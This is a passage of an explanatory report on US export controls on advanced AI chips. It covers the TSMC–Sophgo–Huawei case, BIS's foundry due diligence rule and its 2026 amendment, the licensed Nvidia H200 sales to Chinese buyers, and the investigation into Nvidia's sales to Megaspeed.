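Public estimates of the number of dies come from outside TSMC. Lennart Heim of RAND estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million dies matching Sophgo's design, and that they had probably ended up with Huawei, according to Claims Journal (2025). The Institute for Progress wrote that Huawei had bought more than two million through shell companies, and that TSMC had made more than three million in total for Chinese AI work, only some of them in breach of American rules. It estimated that Huawei had stockpiled enough parts to make about a million of its next processor, the Ascend 910C. Each would reportedly have about 60% of the inference performance of Nvidia's H100. Even the lower estimate means that Huawei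 obtained a large supply of computing power from TSMC, which was supposed to have stopped serving it.

### What TSMC could have noticed

The design of Sophgo's chip is the most awkward sign for TSMC. Tom's Hardware reported that the die closely resembled the original Ascend 910, which TSMC had manufactured for Huawei. A foundry that compared new orders from China with its former customer's designs would have had good reason to ask where Sophgo got this one.

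The type of chip was another warning sign. Since October 2023, BIS guidance had treated a product as a red flag if it had more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that AI processors use), whatever the customer said about its performance. But BIS later concluded that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also exceed its limits, so an order could raise no red flag under this guidance and still need a licence.

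Sophgo's background deserved attention too. It was an affiliate of Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency mining machines, and the two companies shared a co-founder. In 2021 Taiwanese prosecutors raided Bitmain's operations in Taiwan and accused two affiliates of illegally recruiting chip engineers. Four defendants pleaded guilty and paid fines. In August 2024 a Taiwanese research institute reported that Bitmain wanted to challenge Nvidia and AMD in AI chips. This ambition gave Sophgo a believable reason to order an AI processor for itself, but a Chinese company trying to match Nvidia was also likely to want chips that BIS restricted.

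In TSMC's defence, Sophgo was not on any American restricted list when it placed the order (Clarke, *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find*), so a check of its name would have found nothing. TSMC also reported the matter to the authorities and cut Sophgo off soon after it learned of the teardown. Foundries also have a legitimate reason to be careful with customers' designs, because they make chips for competing companies and would lose business if designers thought they were studying the files. But TSMC could have noticed that Sophgo's design looked like a chip it had made before without sharing the design with anyone.

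How much TSMC's ignorance helps it legally depends on which rule it broke, if any. It broke the foreign direct product rule for Huawei only if it knew that Huawei was involved. It may not have known, although BIS could argue that it ignored obvious signs. The limits on AI chips apply even if TSMC was deceived about Huawei. If the dies exceeded those limits, TSMC needed a licence simply because Sophgo was Chinese.

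### The letter, the Entity List and the missing penalty

The government acted first against future shipments. In November 2024 it ordered TSMC to stop shipping advanced chips, those of 7 nanometres or less, to China, according to *The Chip Blockade Tightens* (Harrison, 2024). The nanometre figure refers to a generation of manufacturing process, and a smaller number generally means more transistors in the same area. BIS gave the order in an is-informed letter, which bound TSMC but no other foundry.

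In January 2025 BIS added 16 companies to the Entity List, 14 under China and two under Singapore, in a rule connected with its new requirements for foundries. The government blacklisted Sophgo that month over the TSMC chips in Huawei's processor, according to Verdict. The listing ruled out Sophgo as a customer, but anyone could repeat the scheme by setting up a new, unlisted company.

In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the investigation. Its sources based the figure on the usual maximum fine, which is twice the value of the sales. A $1 billion fine would therefore imply sales of $500 million, or about $170 a die if Heim's estimate is right. A finished AI processor can sell for thousands of dollars, so even the maximum fine could be small compared with what the chips were worth to Huawei.

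*TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation* (Cao, 2025) reported that it was unclear how or when the case would end. The Institute for Progress described a $1 billion fine as already "being assessed". BIS does not appear to have announced any penalty since, but that is weak evidence that it has dropped the matter. Applied Materials settled its case about three and a half years after its last illegal shipment, and the same interval would put a settlement with TSMC in the spring of 2028.

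### The foundry due diligence rule

BIS published the foundry due diligence rule, its general response to the Sophgo problem, on 16 January 2025, four days before President Biden left office. To deal with customers who lie about a chip's performance, BIS decided that foundries should stop relying on a customer's word and use facts that they or a trusted company could check.

Under the rule, when a foundry or packager exports an advanced logic chip, BIS presumes that the chip belongs in 3A090.a, the upper tier of restricted AI chips, and that its maker designed or marketed it for data centres. Logic chips process data, and they count as advanced if the foundry makes them with a 16- or 14-nanometre process or newer, or uses non-planar transistors. That covers many chips for phones and cars. A foundry handling such an order would go through the following steps.

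1. It checks who designed the chip. The presumption falls away if BIS has approved the designer. The first list of approved designers had 33 names, mostly large American companies such as Nvidia, Apple and Intel.
2. If BIS has not approved the designer, the foundry checks whether it counts as authorised. This temporary status is for designers with headquarters in Taiwan or in certain countries that cooperate on export controls. The designer cannot be located in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, or have its ultimate parent there, and it must agree to give the foundry information for BIS.
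3. If the designer is neither approved nor authorised, the foundry can package the chip itself, outside the arms-embargoed countries and Macau, and certify that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For products without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.
4. A packager on a second approved list can make the same certification. That list began with 24 companies, including TSMC itself and Samsung.
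5. If none of these routes works, the foundry has to treat the chip as a restricted AI chip and get a licence wherever such a chip needs one.

The foundry doesn't have to accept the designer's figure for the number of transistors. The rule uses an approximation:

approximated transistor count = transistors the process can fit in a square millimetre × die area in square millimetres

A product's transistor count is the sum for all the dies in its package. Suppose a process can fit 90 million transistors in a square millimetre. A die of 300 square millimetres counts as 27 billion and passes, but a package with two of them counts as 54 billion and fails. A die as large as the H100's, at 814 square millimetres, would count as about 73 billion. The designer cannot lower the count by claiming to have left part of the die empty, because the formula uses the number of transistors the process could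 fit.

This would have made the Sophgo order much harder. As a Chinese company, Sophgo could not have been approved or authorised, so only a transistor count could have rebutted the presumption, and a large AI die would have had too many transistors. Sophgo's denial that it dealt with Huawei would not have changed the result.

Foundries also have to report to BIS every three months on restricted or presumed restricted chips they make for authorised designers. Each report names the designer, describes the chips and gives the quantities sold. It also includes a questionnaire about the designer's legitimacy as a business, any parties to the deal who are on a restricted list, and other warning signs, such as a buyer who seems to be paying too much. Any "yes" that remains unresolved is a red flag. BIS put this duty on foundries because very few companies can make such chips, while many design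 or package them.

The reports let BIS look for patterns across customers, but only after a delay. BIS receives the figures for May, June and July by the end of August, so it may not learn of a delivery made on 1 May for four months. The foundry therefore has to catch bad orders through its own checks before they ship.

### What changed on 19 November 2026

Designers could exploit a weakness in the transistor count without lying. For example, a die of 250 square millimetres with a total processing performance of 2,000 has a performance density of 8, which puts it in the upper tier of restricted chips. On the process in the example above, it counts as only 22.5 billion transistors, so the presumption does not apply. The chip still needs a licence for China, but the foundry again has to rely on what the customer says about the chip's performance.

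Some Chinese AI chip designers could still use TSMC's 7-nanometre process until 19 November 2026, according to a source cited in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Reuters, which wrote the article, could not verify how those arrangements worked.

On that date BIS closed both transistor-count routes to some designers, in the same rule that restricted remote access to chips in foreign data centres. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, explains that the routes are now closed to designers located in China, Russia or another country in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, and to designers whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of those countries. The effect on designers in different places is roughly as follows.

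| Where the designer and its parent are based | Approved or authorised status | Transistor count by the foundry or an approved packager |
|---|---|---|
| China | Not available | Closed since 19 November 2026 |
| Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil | Approved status only | Closed since 19 November 2026 |
| Taiwan or Japan | Available | Still available |

A Chinese designer can therefore no longer rebut the presumption and needs a licence unless an exception applies. Ordering through a Taiwanese subsidiary does not avoid this, because the location of the parent's headquarters also counts. According to 이, the change targets Chinese-owned front companies in Southeast Asia that could split an AI chip into parts below the transistor limit and have Korean or Taiwanese foundries make the parts. BIS stated a broader aim, to oversee companies from certain countries that use advanced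 factories elsewhere.

TSMC immediately told staff to halt affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer had a licence, two people told Reuters. They said it would generally limit the Chinese designers concerned to its 28- and 40-nanometre processes, and only for chips without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. TSMC also told staff to look more closely at customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packagers and shipping routes, including for orders that came through companies in Europe, Japan or the United States. Publicly, it said only that it would comply with the new rules.

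### Who has to prove what

Ordinarily, a seller with no red flag may accept what its customer says. Under the foundry rule, however, a foundry must treat an advanced chip as restricted unless someone can establish that it is harmless. The foundry also gains nothing by avoiding awkward questions, because without the answers it cannot ship the chip where a licence is required.

This is a reasonable burden to put on TSMC. It knows its manufacturing process better than BIS does, and it can measure a die regardless of what the designer tells it. In the Sophgo case, investigators started after Huawei had probably received millions of dies. A presumption that stops an order before production avoids that problem.

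But the rule still relies on the foundry knowing who its customer is. A company that hides its Chinese owner and sets up in Taiwan may look like an authorised designer, and the foundry may then accept its figures for the chip's performance. The 2025 rule made it harder to lie about a chip, while the 2026 amendment gave companies more to gain by lying about who owns the designer. TSMC's new checks on shareholders and parent companies are at least as important as its transistor counts, but they depend on company registers and customers' statements, which are much easier to falsify than the size of a die.

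The presumption also stops chips that have little to do with AI. Carmakers and consumer electronics companies still use many 14- and 16-nanometre chips. TSMC held back some orders from both Chinese and non-Chinese designers while it checked them, according to InternetUA's *TSMC призупинила постачання чипів через нові обмеження США* (2026), citing Nikkei Asia. Morales writes in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules* (2026) that designers now have to prove that their chips comply.

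Small designers bear much of this burden. 이 notes that they had relied on the transistor count because they lacked approved status. For example, a small Malaysian company might design a car chip with two billion transistors and have it made on a 16-nanometre process. In October 2026 the foundry could have packaged the chip, certified the count and shipped it to Malaysia. A month later the company would have needed approved status or a licence to receive the same chip, although it had less than a tenth of the permitted transistors. Nvidia, which designs the chips that worry BIS most, was on the approved list from the start.

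To apply for approved status, a company must give BIS details of its ownership and record-keeping and certify that it will follow the rules. Several agencies then review the application and may want to inspect the company before deciding. When BIS extended the application deadline in April 2026, it expected 75 more requests and 38 more hours of paperwork in total, according to PolicyRisk's *More Time for Techies*. That is about half an hour per application, which seems far too low for a small firm without an export lawyer.

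The restrictions will affect some designers more than others. SkyeChip, a Malaysian company, expects no material impact, according to Design And Reuse's *SkyeChip sees no material impact from new US chip export restrictions*. A designer that uses older processes would have no presumption to rebut, and one with an American parent may be able to receive its chips without a licence.

Chip designers in Taiwan and Japan have until 31 December 2026 to apply for approved status, as BIS has extended the deadline from 13 April. After that, applicants may count as authorised for only 180 days. A company that applies on the last day would lose its authorised status at the end of June 2027 if BIS had not approved it by then. It could still use the transistor count to show that its smaller chips are not restricted, but its larger ones would need a licence wherever restricted AI chips do.

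## Licensed H200 sales to China: conditions on the buyer and scrutiny of the licensor

TSMC's chips reached Huawei without permission from BIS, but BIS licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 to named Chinese buyers and attached conditions to protect the purpose of the controls.

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, and AMD its comparable MI325X, in China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to JD Supra. The H200 combines the H100's processor with more and faster memory. Its total processing performance (TPP) is about 15,800, more than three times the threshold for the upper tier of restricted chips and 6.7 times the H20's.

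The government collects its 25% as a tariff. BIS requires Nvidia's chips to pass through an American testing laboratory on the way from Taiwan to China, which Tang and Tran describe as a way to make the tariff payable. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the government raised tariffs at the same time on chips defined by the same performance thresholds. An import duty is easier to defend legally than the 15% share of H20 revenue the government sought earlier, because it is not a fee for a licence. But the chips then leave for China from an American state, so an exporter could still argue that the duty is a disguised tax on exports.

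### The conditions in the January 2026 rule

Until January 2026, BIS presumed it would refuse licences for chips such as the H200. Under the rule it published on 15 January, BIS considers applications case by case if the exporter supplies certain certifications, though it can still refuse a complete application. The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS still presumes refusal for chips shipped directly from Taiwan to China and for chips sent to a Chinese company's data centre in a third country.

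A chip qualifies only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD advertises the MI325X with 6,000 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth and about 2,615 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 20,900. BIS therefore set the ceiling just above a chip already on sale. It also included memory bandwidth, which it had left out of its 2023 limits. To discourage companies from designing new chips just under the ceiling, BIS limited the policy to chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule, and it requires applicants to explain any change in a chip's specifications since launch.

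An independent laboratory checks the chips' specifications before every shipment, and can do so by testing a sample it chooses from each batch. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial stake in any party to the sale beyond its fee. This is the only condition for which BIS requires an outsider to verify what the exporter has certified. It is also the condition least likely to catch anyone, because nobody seriously suspects Nvidia of shipping chips that are faster than it claims, and testing a chip doesn't show who will use it.

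Sales of a chip to China and Macau cannot exceed half of its sales for use in the United States. The cap is set in units in the rule's introduction and in total processing performance (TPP) in its binding text, but the result is the same for a single model. The American total includes every sale since the model first went on sale, even of H200s that data centres have since retired. Each model has its own cap, so AMD's sales do not reduce Nvidia's allowance. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the policy would let Chinese companies buy just under a million H200s, which implies American sales of just under two million. Nvidia supplies the American figure, and BIS can check it against the company's records.

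The exporter must also certify that Chinese orders will not delay any American customer's order for its advanced chips or divert foundry capacity from chips for American users. This is much harder to check, because Nvidia and its suppliers hold the production schedules, and even they would have to estimate what a factory would have made without the Chinese orders. The promise is also hard to keep in a market where customers often wait for chips. The supply certification and the volume cap protect America's lead in computing power, but neither affects which Chinese users get the chips.

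That depends on the remaining conditions, most of which rely on the buyer:

- The exporter confirms that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons use, and that no party to the sale is on the Entity List. None of the barred users may have remote access to the chips either.
- The buyer describes how it screens its customers and how it physically secures the chips, and the exporter passes the descriptions to BIS.
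- The exporter lists the intended remote users who are in China, Russia or six other places, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. It gets the names from the buyer or another party to the sale.
- If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter verifies, through the buyer if necessary, that it will not transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission from BIS. Barred users may not have remote access to those models.

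The list of remote users reveals much more than anything the seller in the Singapore example had to provide. But it covers only the users intended at the time of the application, and a cloud company gains new customers every week. Unless the licence requires updates, the list will soon be out of date.

Read literally, the condition on model weights would stop a cloud company from publishing the weights of a model trained on licensed H200s, because the company could not disclose every user in advance. Alibaba, for example, publishes the weights of many of its models for anyone to download. The condition would be hard to enforce, because BIS would have to prove which chips had trained the model.

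BIS says it will "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certifications by any methods it considers appropriate. But in China, American officials need the government's cooperation to carry out an end-use check, a visit to confirm that goods are where the buyer said and that the buyer is using them as agreed. Tang and Tran add that buyers can redirect chips after import and use shell companies to hide the real user, and that China's policy of sharing technology between civilian companies and the armed forces blurs the distinction BIS is trying to enforce.

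BIS can act against an exporter that makes a false certification, because a false statement in a licence application is itself a violation. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists this risk among the rule's burdens on exporters. But an exporter that passes on a buyer's lie in good faith has probably done what BIS required.

### What BIS approved

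Licence applications are normally confidential, but the Export Control Reform Act allows disclosure if withholding them would be against the national interest. On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee announced in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* that it was releasing records on AI chip licences for China. These records name individual buyers, whereas the committee's earlier *BIS Approved More than $23B of Tech Licenses to Blacklisted Companies* gave totals for companies on the Entity List and reported that BIS had denied only 8% of those licences.

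Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved exports of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, out of about 3.4 million requested. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) breaks down the main approvals by supplier. The last column shows which buyers the committee identified as on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies.

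| Buyer, including subsidiaries | Nvidia chips | AMD chips | Identified as on the Pentagon's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 | Yes |
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 | No |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – | Yes |
| DiDi | – | 75,000 | No |
| Kuaishou | – | 75,000 | No |
| Baidu | 43,000 | – | Yes |
| BYD | 4,000 | – | Yes |

These buyers account for 572,000 chips, which leaves about 308,000 for others. The repeated figure of 75,000 suggests that BIS set a standard maximum for each supplier's sales to each buyer. That maximum was much lower than the companies had hoped for. Nvidia had applied in December 2025 to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026).

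BIS therefore turned down or left pending about three quarters of the chips requested. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, took this as a sign that officials were not approving everything they received. The figure is good evidence that BIS limited quantities, but weaker evidence that it examined the buyers. According to the committee, every application from Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low". Identical ratings could not help officials decide which buyers to investigate.

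BIS replied that several government agencies were involved in the decisions and that it had told Congress about denials as well as approvals. Nvidia said the review had taken more than half a year. Neither statement shows that anyone visited a buyer's office.

### Why a place on the Pentagon's list did not bar a licence

Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are all on the Pentagon's list. They account for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31%. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called this share "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had done any serious national security review.

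The Pentagon publishes the list under Section 1260H of a 2021 defence act. The list mainly affects the Pentagon's own purchasing, and being on it does not alone ban exports to a company. In its conditions for H200 licences, BIS named parties covered by part 744 of the EAR, such as those on the Entity List, but did not mention the Section 1260H list. BIS could therefore license sales to all four companies under the letter of the rule.

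Some buyers were added to the list only after BIS had approved their licences, according to a Bloomberg Law report that Inquisitr cites. That timing is also part of the explanation, but it does not apply to Tencent, which had been on the list since January 2025.

BIS should still have considered the list in its review. It bars sales to any "military end user", which can include a private company whose activities support military uses. The Pentagon's finding that a company has military ties does not establish whether it meets that definition, but it is an obvious reason to check. If BIS checked and was satisfied, it has not explained why. Two government departments have reached conclusions about these companies that are hard to reconcile, and an exporter can reasonably rely on the department that issues its licences.

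In July 2026 Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters reported that a unit of ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, was among the latest companies BIS had allowed to buy advanced Nvidia and AMD chips. ZTE pleaded guilty in 2017 to breaking American export law by shipping goods to Iran.

### The approved company with an empty office

On 7 November 2026 the New York Times published the results of a search for two approved companies. *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi* (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher, 2026), a Turkish translation of the article, describes the registered address of one of them, New Matrix, which the administration had cleared to build H200s into AI computers. The address was an empty grey shell in an industrial park on the edge of Beijing, with wires hanging in place of lights. New Matrix was 17 months old, had little information about it online, and was not listed in the building's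 directory.

The owner also had ties to a Chinese private equity fund that the United States blacklisted in 2024. Two analysts thought New Matrix might be a cover company for businesses linked to the fund, but 彭 (2026) stresses in *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」* that they inferred this and that no government has confirmed it. The second company, Maginfra, shared patents and staff with Inspur, a server maker that the United States blacklisted in 2023 for supporting China's military, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai fantomcégek jutottak Nvidia AI-chipekhez* (2026).

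Mast went further and called both companies "fake", which is more than the evidence shows. New companies often register at an address where nobody works, and New Matrix might have had a workshop elsewhere. But assembling AI servers takes a building, workers and a lot of electricity, and neither New Matrix's website nor its landlord gave any sign that it had them.

New Matrix was recently founded and had almost no online presence, both warning signs in BIS's May 2025 guidance, and a visit to its address would have raised another doubt. Nvidia had reason to make these checks because it had named the company in its applications, and BIS had even more reason because it was deciding whether to approve the sale. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House National Security Council, doubted that either Nvidia or BIS was doing enough to ensure that buyers followed the licence terms, according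 to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*.

Neither the number of chips allocated to New Matrix nor the number it received is public. It may have received none.

### How many chips arrived

The released tables, dated 11 May 2026, mark the licences "Approved, not shipped". The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* reports that shipments had started by July, when Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House committee that there had been "very few".

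Neither BIS nor Nvidia appears to have published a count since, but Nvidia's revenue allows a rough estimate. In the quarter ending July 2026, H200 sales to customers based in China made up less than 1% of its data centre revenue, according to AiSeek's *US approves New Matrix for H200 chips* (2026). In the following quarter, sales of the H200 and related chips in China brought in $2.4 billion, Inquisitr reports. If Nvidia charged $25,000 to $30,000 a chip, that would be 80,000 to 96,000 chips, or around a tenth of the number on the approved licences. There is no comparable figure for AMD.

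Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) reports that on 17 November Colette Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company would send no more licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) notes that Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter assumes no revenue from data centre processors in China. The committee released its records two days after the announcement, so the release cannot have caused the decision, although the New York Times article may have contributed to it.

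Beijing had held back sales from the start. Nusca (2026), in *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders*, reports that in early January, before BIS published its rule, officials asked technology companies to stop ordering the chip. In May Nvidia still did not know whether it would sell any H200s there, according to Caixin's *Nvidia Still Not Sure It Can Sell H200 Chips in China* (2026). China's import policy therefore probably limited deliveries more than the American volume cap, which would have allowed several times as many.

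### For and against the sales

Supporters of the sales made an economic argument and a strategic one. Trump promised that the sales would support American jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers. The Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* quotes Nvidia making much the same case. The benefit so far is small. The $2.4 billion was about 2% of Nvidia's reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, and a 25% tariff on those sales would bring the government about $600 million.

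The strategic argument is that China should depend on American technology. If Chinese developers write their software for Nvidia's chips, they will find it harder to switch to Huawei's, and Huawei will earn less to spend on catching up. Kessler said in a BIS statement that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The administration also argued that the chips were generations behind the latest ones, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026).

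This argument assumes that Beijing will let its companies become dependent, and there is little sign of that. Tang and Tran cite reports that officials made some import approvals conditional on also buying Chinese chips, in a ratio of 70 to 30. They think Beijing would use the H200 temporarily while its own factories expanded. In that case, China would get extra computing power when it needs it most, and the United States would gain little lasting influence.

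Opponents worry most about that computing power. Tang and Tran estimate that the policy would allow more than twice as many H200s as the number of comparable chips Chinese factories could make in 2026. Measured by TPP, the 879,868 approved chips would provide at least as much computing power as 5.9 million H20s. This comparison is fair for training but exaggerates the gain for running models, because the H20 runs models unusually well for its TPP.

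The volume cap does little to answer this objection. It limits China's purchases of a chip relative to American purchases of the same chip, and American companies can also buy newer and better chips, so the cap helps preserve an American lead. But it does not prevent China from training an AI model good enough for military use, because that depends on how much computing power China has, regardless of how much the United States has.

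At a House hearing in January 2026, lawmakers and expert witnesses rejected the idea that China was about to overtake the United States in AI, but all warned against giving it more access to advanced chips (Nextgov, *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200*, 2026). Executives at leading American AI laboratories told Albergotti (*The biggest fear in the AI race*, 2025) that Chinese companies with H200s would become stronger competitors in other countries.

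The military objection is harder to test. Nobody has publicly shown that a licensed H200 reached a forbidden user, but there have been few deliveries and little time to look. The conditions also cover who uses the chips and the models trained on them, but they cannot stop what a commercial developer learns on H200s from later helping a military project, even if the developer complies fully.

Critics also questioned how independent the licensing decision was. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) reports that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, helped direct a trade association's nearly $10.5 million lobbying campaign to keep sales to China open. CBS's sources said Teter spoke several times a day with officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Lutnick faces Senate questions about the sales, according to AP's *Nvidia chip sales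 to China put commerce secretary under Senate scrutiny* (2026). Lobbying is legal, and frequent contact does not prove that Nvidia influenced any particular licence. But BIS relies on Nvidia for much of the information in an application, so it needs some independence from the company to judge that information.

### Bills to limit the licences

One of Congress's two main attempts to restrict such sales was Senator Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies offer their advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China or another country under an arms embargo. The Senate included it in its version of the 2026 defence bill, but negotiators left it out of the final text in December 2025, the same month Trump approved the H200 sales. It does not appear to have become law since. The supply certification in BIS's January rule has a similar aim, but lets the exporter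 judge whether any American customer is waiting.

Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) describes the original draft of Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act, which would require the administration to notify Congress before adversaries could buy chips at least as capable as the H20. Congress would then have 30 days to block the sale by joint resolution. The version that the House committee approved would also ban sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026).

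The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026 despite White House opposition, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026) reports that the committee advanced a group of other bipartisan export control bills in April. By about July, the Senate Armed Services Committee had added AI OVERWATCH and the Chip Security Act, which concerns tracking smuggled chips, to its defence bill for fiscal year 2027, Forkast reports. Negotiators could still remove AI OVERWATCH, as they did with the GAIN AI Act a year earlier.

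Even if AI OVERWATCH becomes law, Congress will struggle to block a sale that the president supports. The president can veto a joint resolution, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds majority in both chambers. In 2019, Trump vetoed three resolutions to block arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override him. The requirement to notify Congress in advance might have more effect. The House committee published the names of the H200 buyers six months after the last approvals in its records, too late for anyone outside the government to check the buyers' addresses before BIS decided.

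## Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed: investigation, hearings and the cost to the company

Nvidia needed a licence from BIS to sell H200s to a Chinese company, but not to supply Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed bought billions of dollars of Nvidia technology in a few years and set up data centres in South-East Asia for Chinese clients, according to The New York Times' *The most glaring contradiction in Jensen Huang’s testimony* (2026). American officials have been investigating since 2024 whether some of the chips went on to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since lost his job over the affair, though for less than two weeks, and it has led to inquiries in both houses of Congress.

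### Owners, customers and suppliers

Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman not related to Jensen Huang, started Megaspeed in 2023. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS gives "7Road International" as another name for the Singapore company. 7Road is a Chinese video game maker. Singapore's government described Alice Huang as a former chief executive and chairwoman of Megaspeed and one of its key controllers, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Megaspeed says she left on 30 August 2025.

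Who controls Megaspeed matters legally because the licence rule for advanced chips depends on where a buyer's parent company has its headquarters. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, told Jensen Huang that Alice Huang's holding company had owned Megaspeed directly from about March 2023. Jensen Huang said he had never heard of the holding company and remembered Megaspeed as a Singaporean company with a Singaporean owner, according to Decoding Fox News's (2026) edited transcript. The owner's nationality does not establish where the parent has its headquarters, and a seller cannot apply the rule unless it knows who the parent is.

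Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, was Megaspeed's main customer and financial backer, The New York Times reported. Nvidia's own sales team appears to have introduced Alice Huang to Alibaba in 2022, before Megaspeed existed. None of this was necessarily illegal. Before BIS changed the rules in November 2026, the position was roughly as follows:

- Megaspeed could keep the chips in Malaysia and rent them to Alibaba over the network, on the usual reading of the rules, unless it knew of a forbidden use such as military intelligence.
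- It could not send the servers on to China without a licence.
- If its parent had its headquarters in China, the original sales needed a licence even if the chips never left Malaysia.

Nvidia told the Times in October 2025 that Megaspeed was "running a small commercial cloud" of the kind the rules allowed. The word "small" is doubtful, since Megaspeed had bought billions of dollars of equipment, but if the rest was accurate, Nvidia had a good legal defence.

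Nvidia's chips usually reach customers like Megaspeed through computer manufacturers, which buy the chips, build them into servers and supply the servers to data centres and cloud companies. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang told senators he thought diversion happened after that point. A server maker may therefore know more than Nvidia about a particular order, and investigators asked Nvidia for records of both direct and indirect sales.

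### What investigators have done

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice set out the official chronology in their joint statement of 16 November 2026:

- **2024:** Commerce opened an investigation into possible export violations after its own monitoring picked up suspicious activity.
- **May 2025:** Its investigators asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed.
- **June 2025:** Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean officers carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed in person and interviewed Alice Huang.
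- **Afterwards:** The Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation.

Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, disputes one of these dates. He told House investigators under oath that he had ordered the block himself in October 2025, and that he was certain of the month. Sharpe Research's *Nvidia's top lawyer* (2026), based on the 183-page transcript of Teter's interview, reports that the trigger was a site check in Malaysia where Nvidia's staff were told they could not open some crates.

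If the departments are right, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed within weeks of the request for records, but if Teter is right, Megaspeed could have gone on buying for about four months after federal agents inspected it. Both dates could be correct if Nvidia took two separate steps. Otherwise, its internal records should show which one is.

Teter indicated that Nvidia may also have failed to tell the server makers about the block, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's summary of his testimony, *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). A server maker unaware of the block could have kept filling Megaspeed's orders.

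Singapore's police investigated suspected false declarations over server purchases. They found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence, but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in Megaspeed. Singapore has barred her from returning and is still investigating the company and six other people. The warning is relevant to Nvidia's checks because, under BIS guidance, sellers should find out who controls a buyer.

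On 23 November 2026 BIS announced that it was adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting chips, which is not a finding that they had done so. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and says it follows American and local law, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). The listing makes new purchases very difficult, but Megaspeed keeps the chips it already has.

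The strongest public allegation of diversion is the 8 December indictment of the Chinese electronics executive who allegedly worked for Megaspeed. Prosecutors have not yet proved the allegation. A week earlier, the Times had reported, citing corporate records, that at least three companies in China tied to Alice Huang had obtained restricted Nvidia chips. This does not establish that Megaspeed supplied them.

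As of 8 December, Sharpe Research had found no report that Alice Huang had been charged. A Justice Department official told Newsweek on 3 December that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Jensen Huang or Nvidia. Separately, two sources told Reuters that Alice Huang was probably a Chinese intelligence asset who shared information, but Reuters could not verify the press reports about suspected spying, and Beijing denies them.

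### From "no evidence" to smuggling
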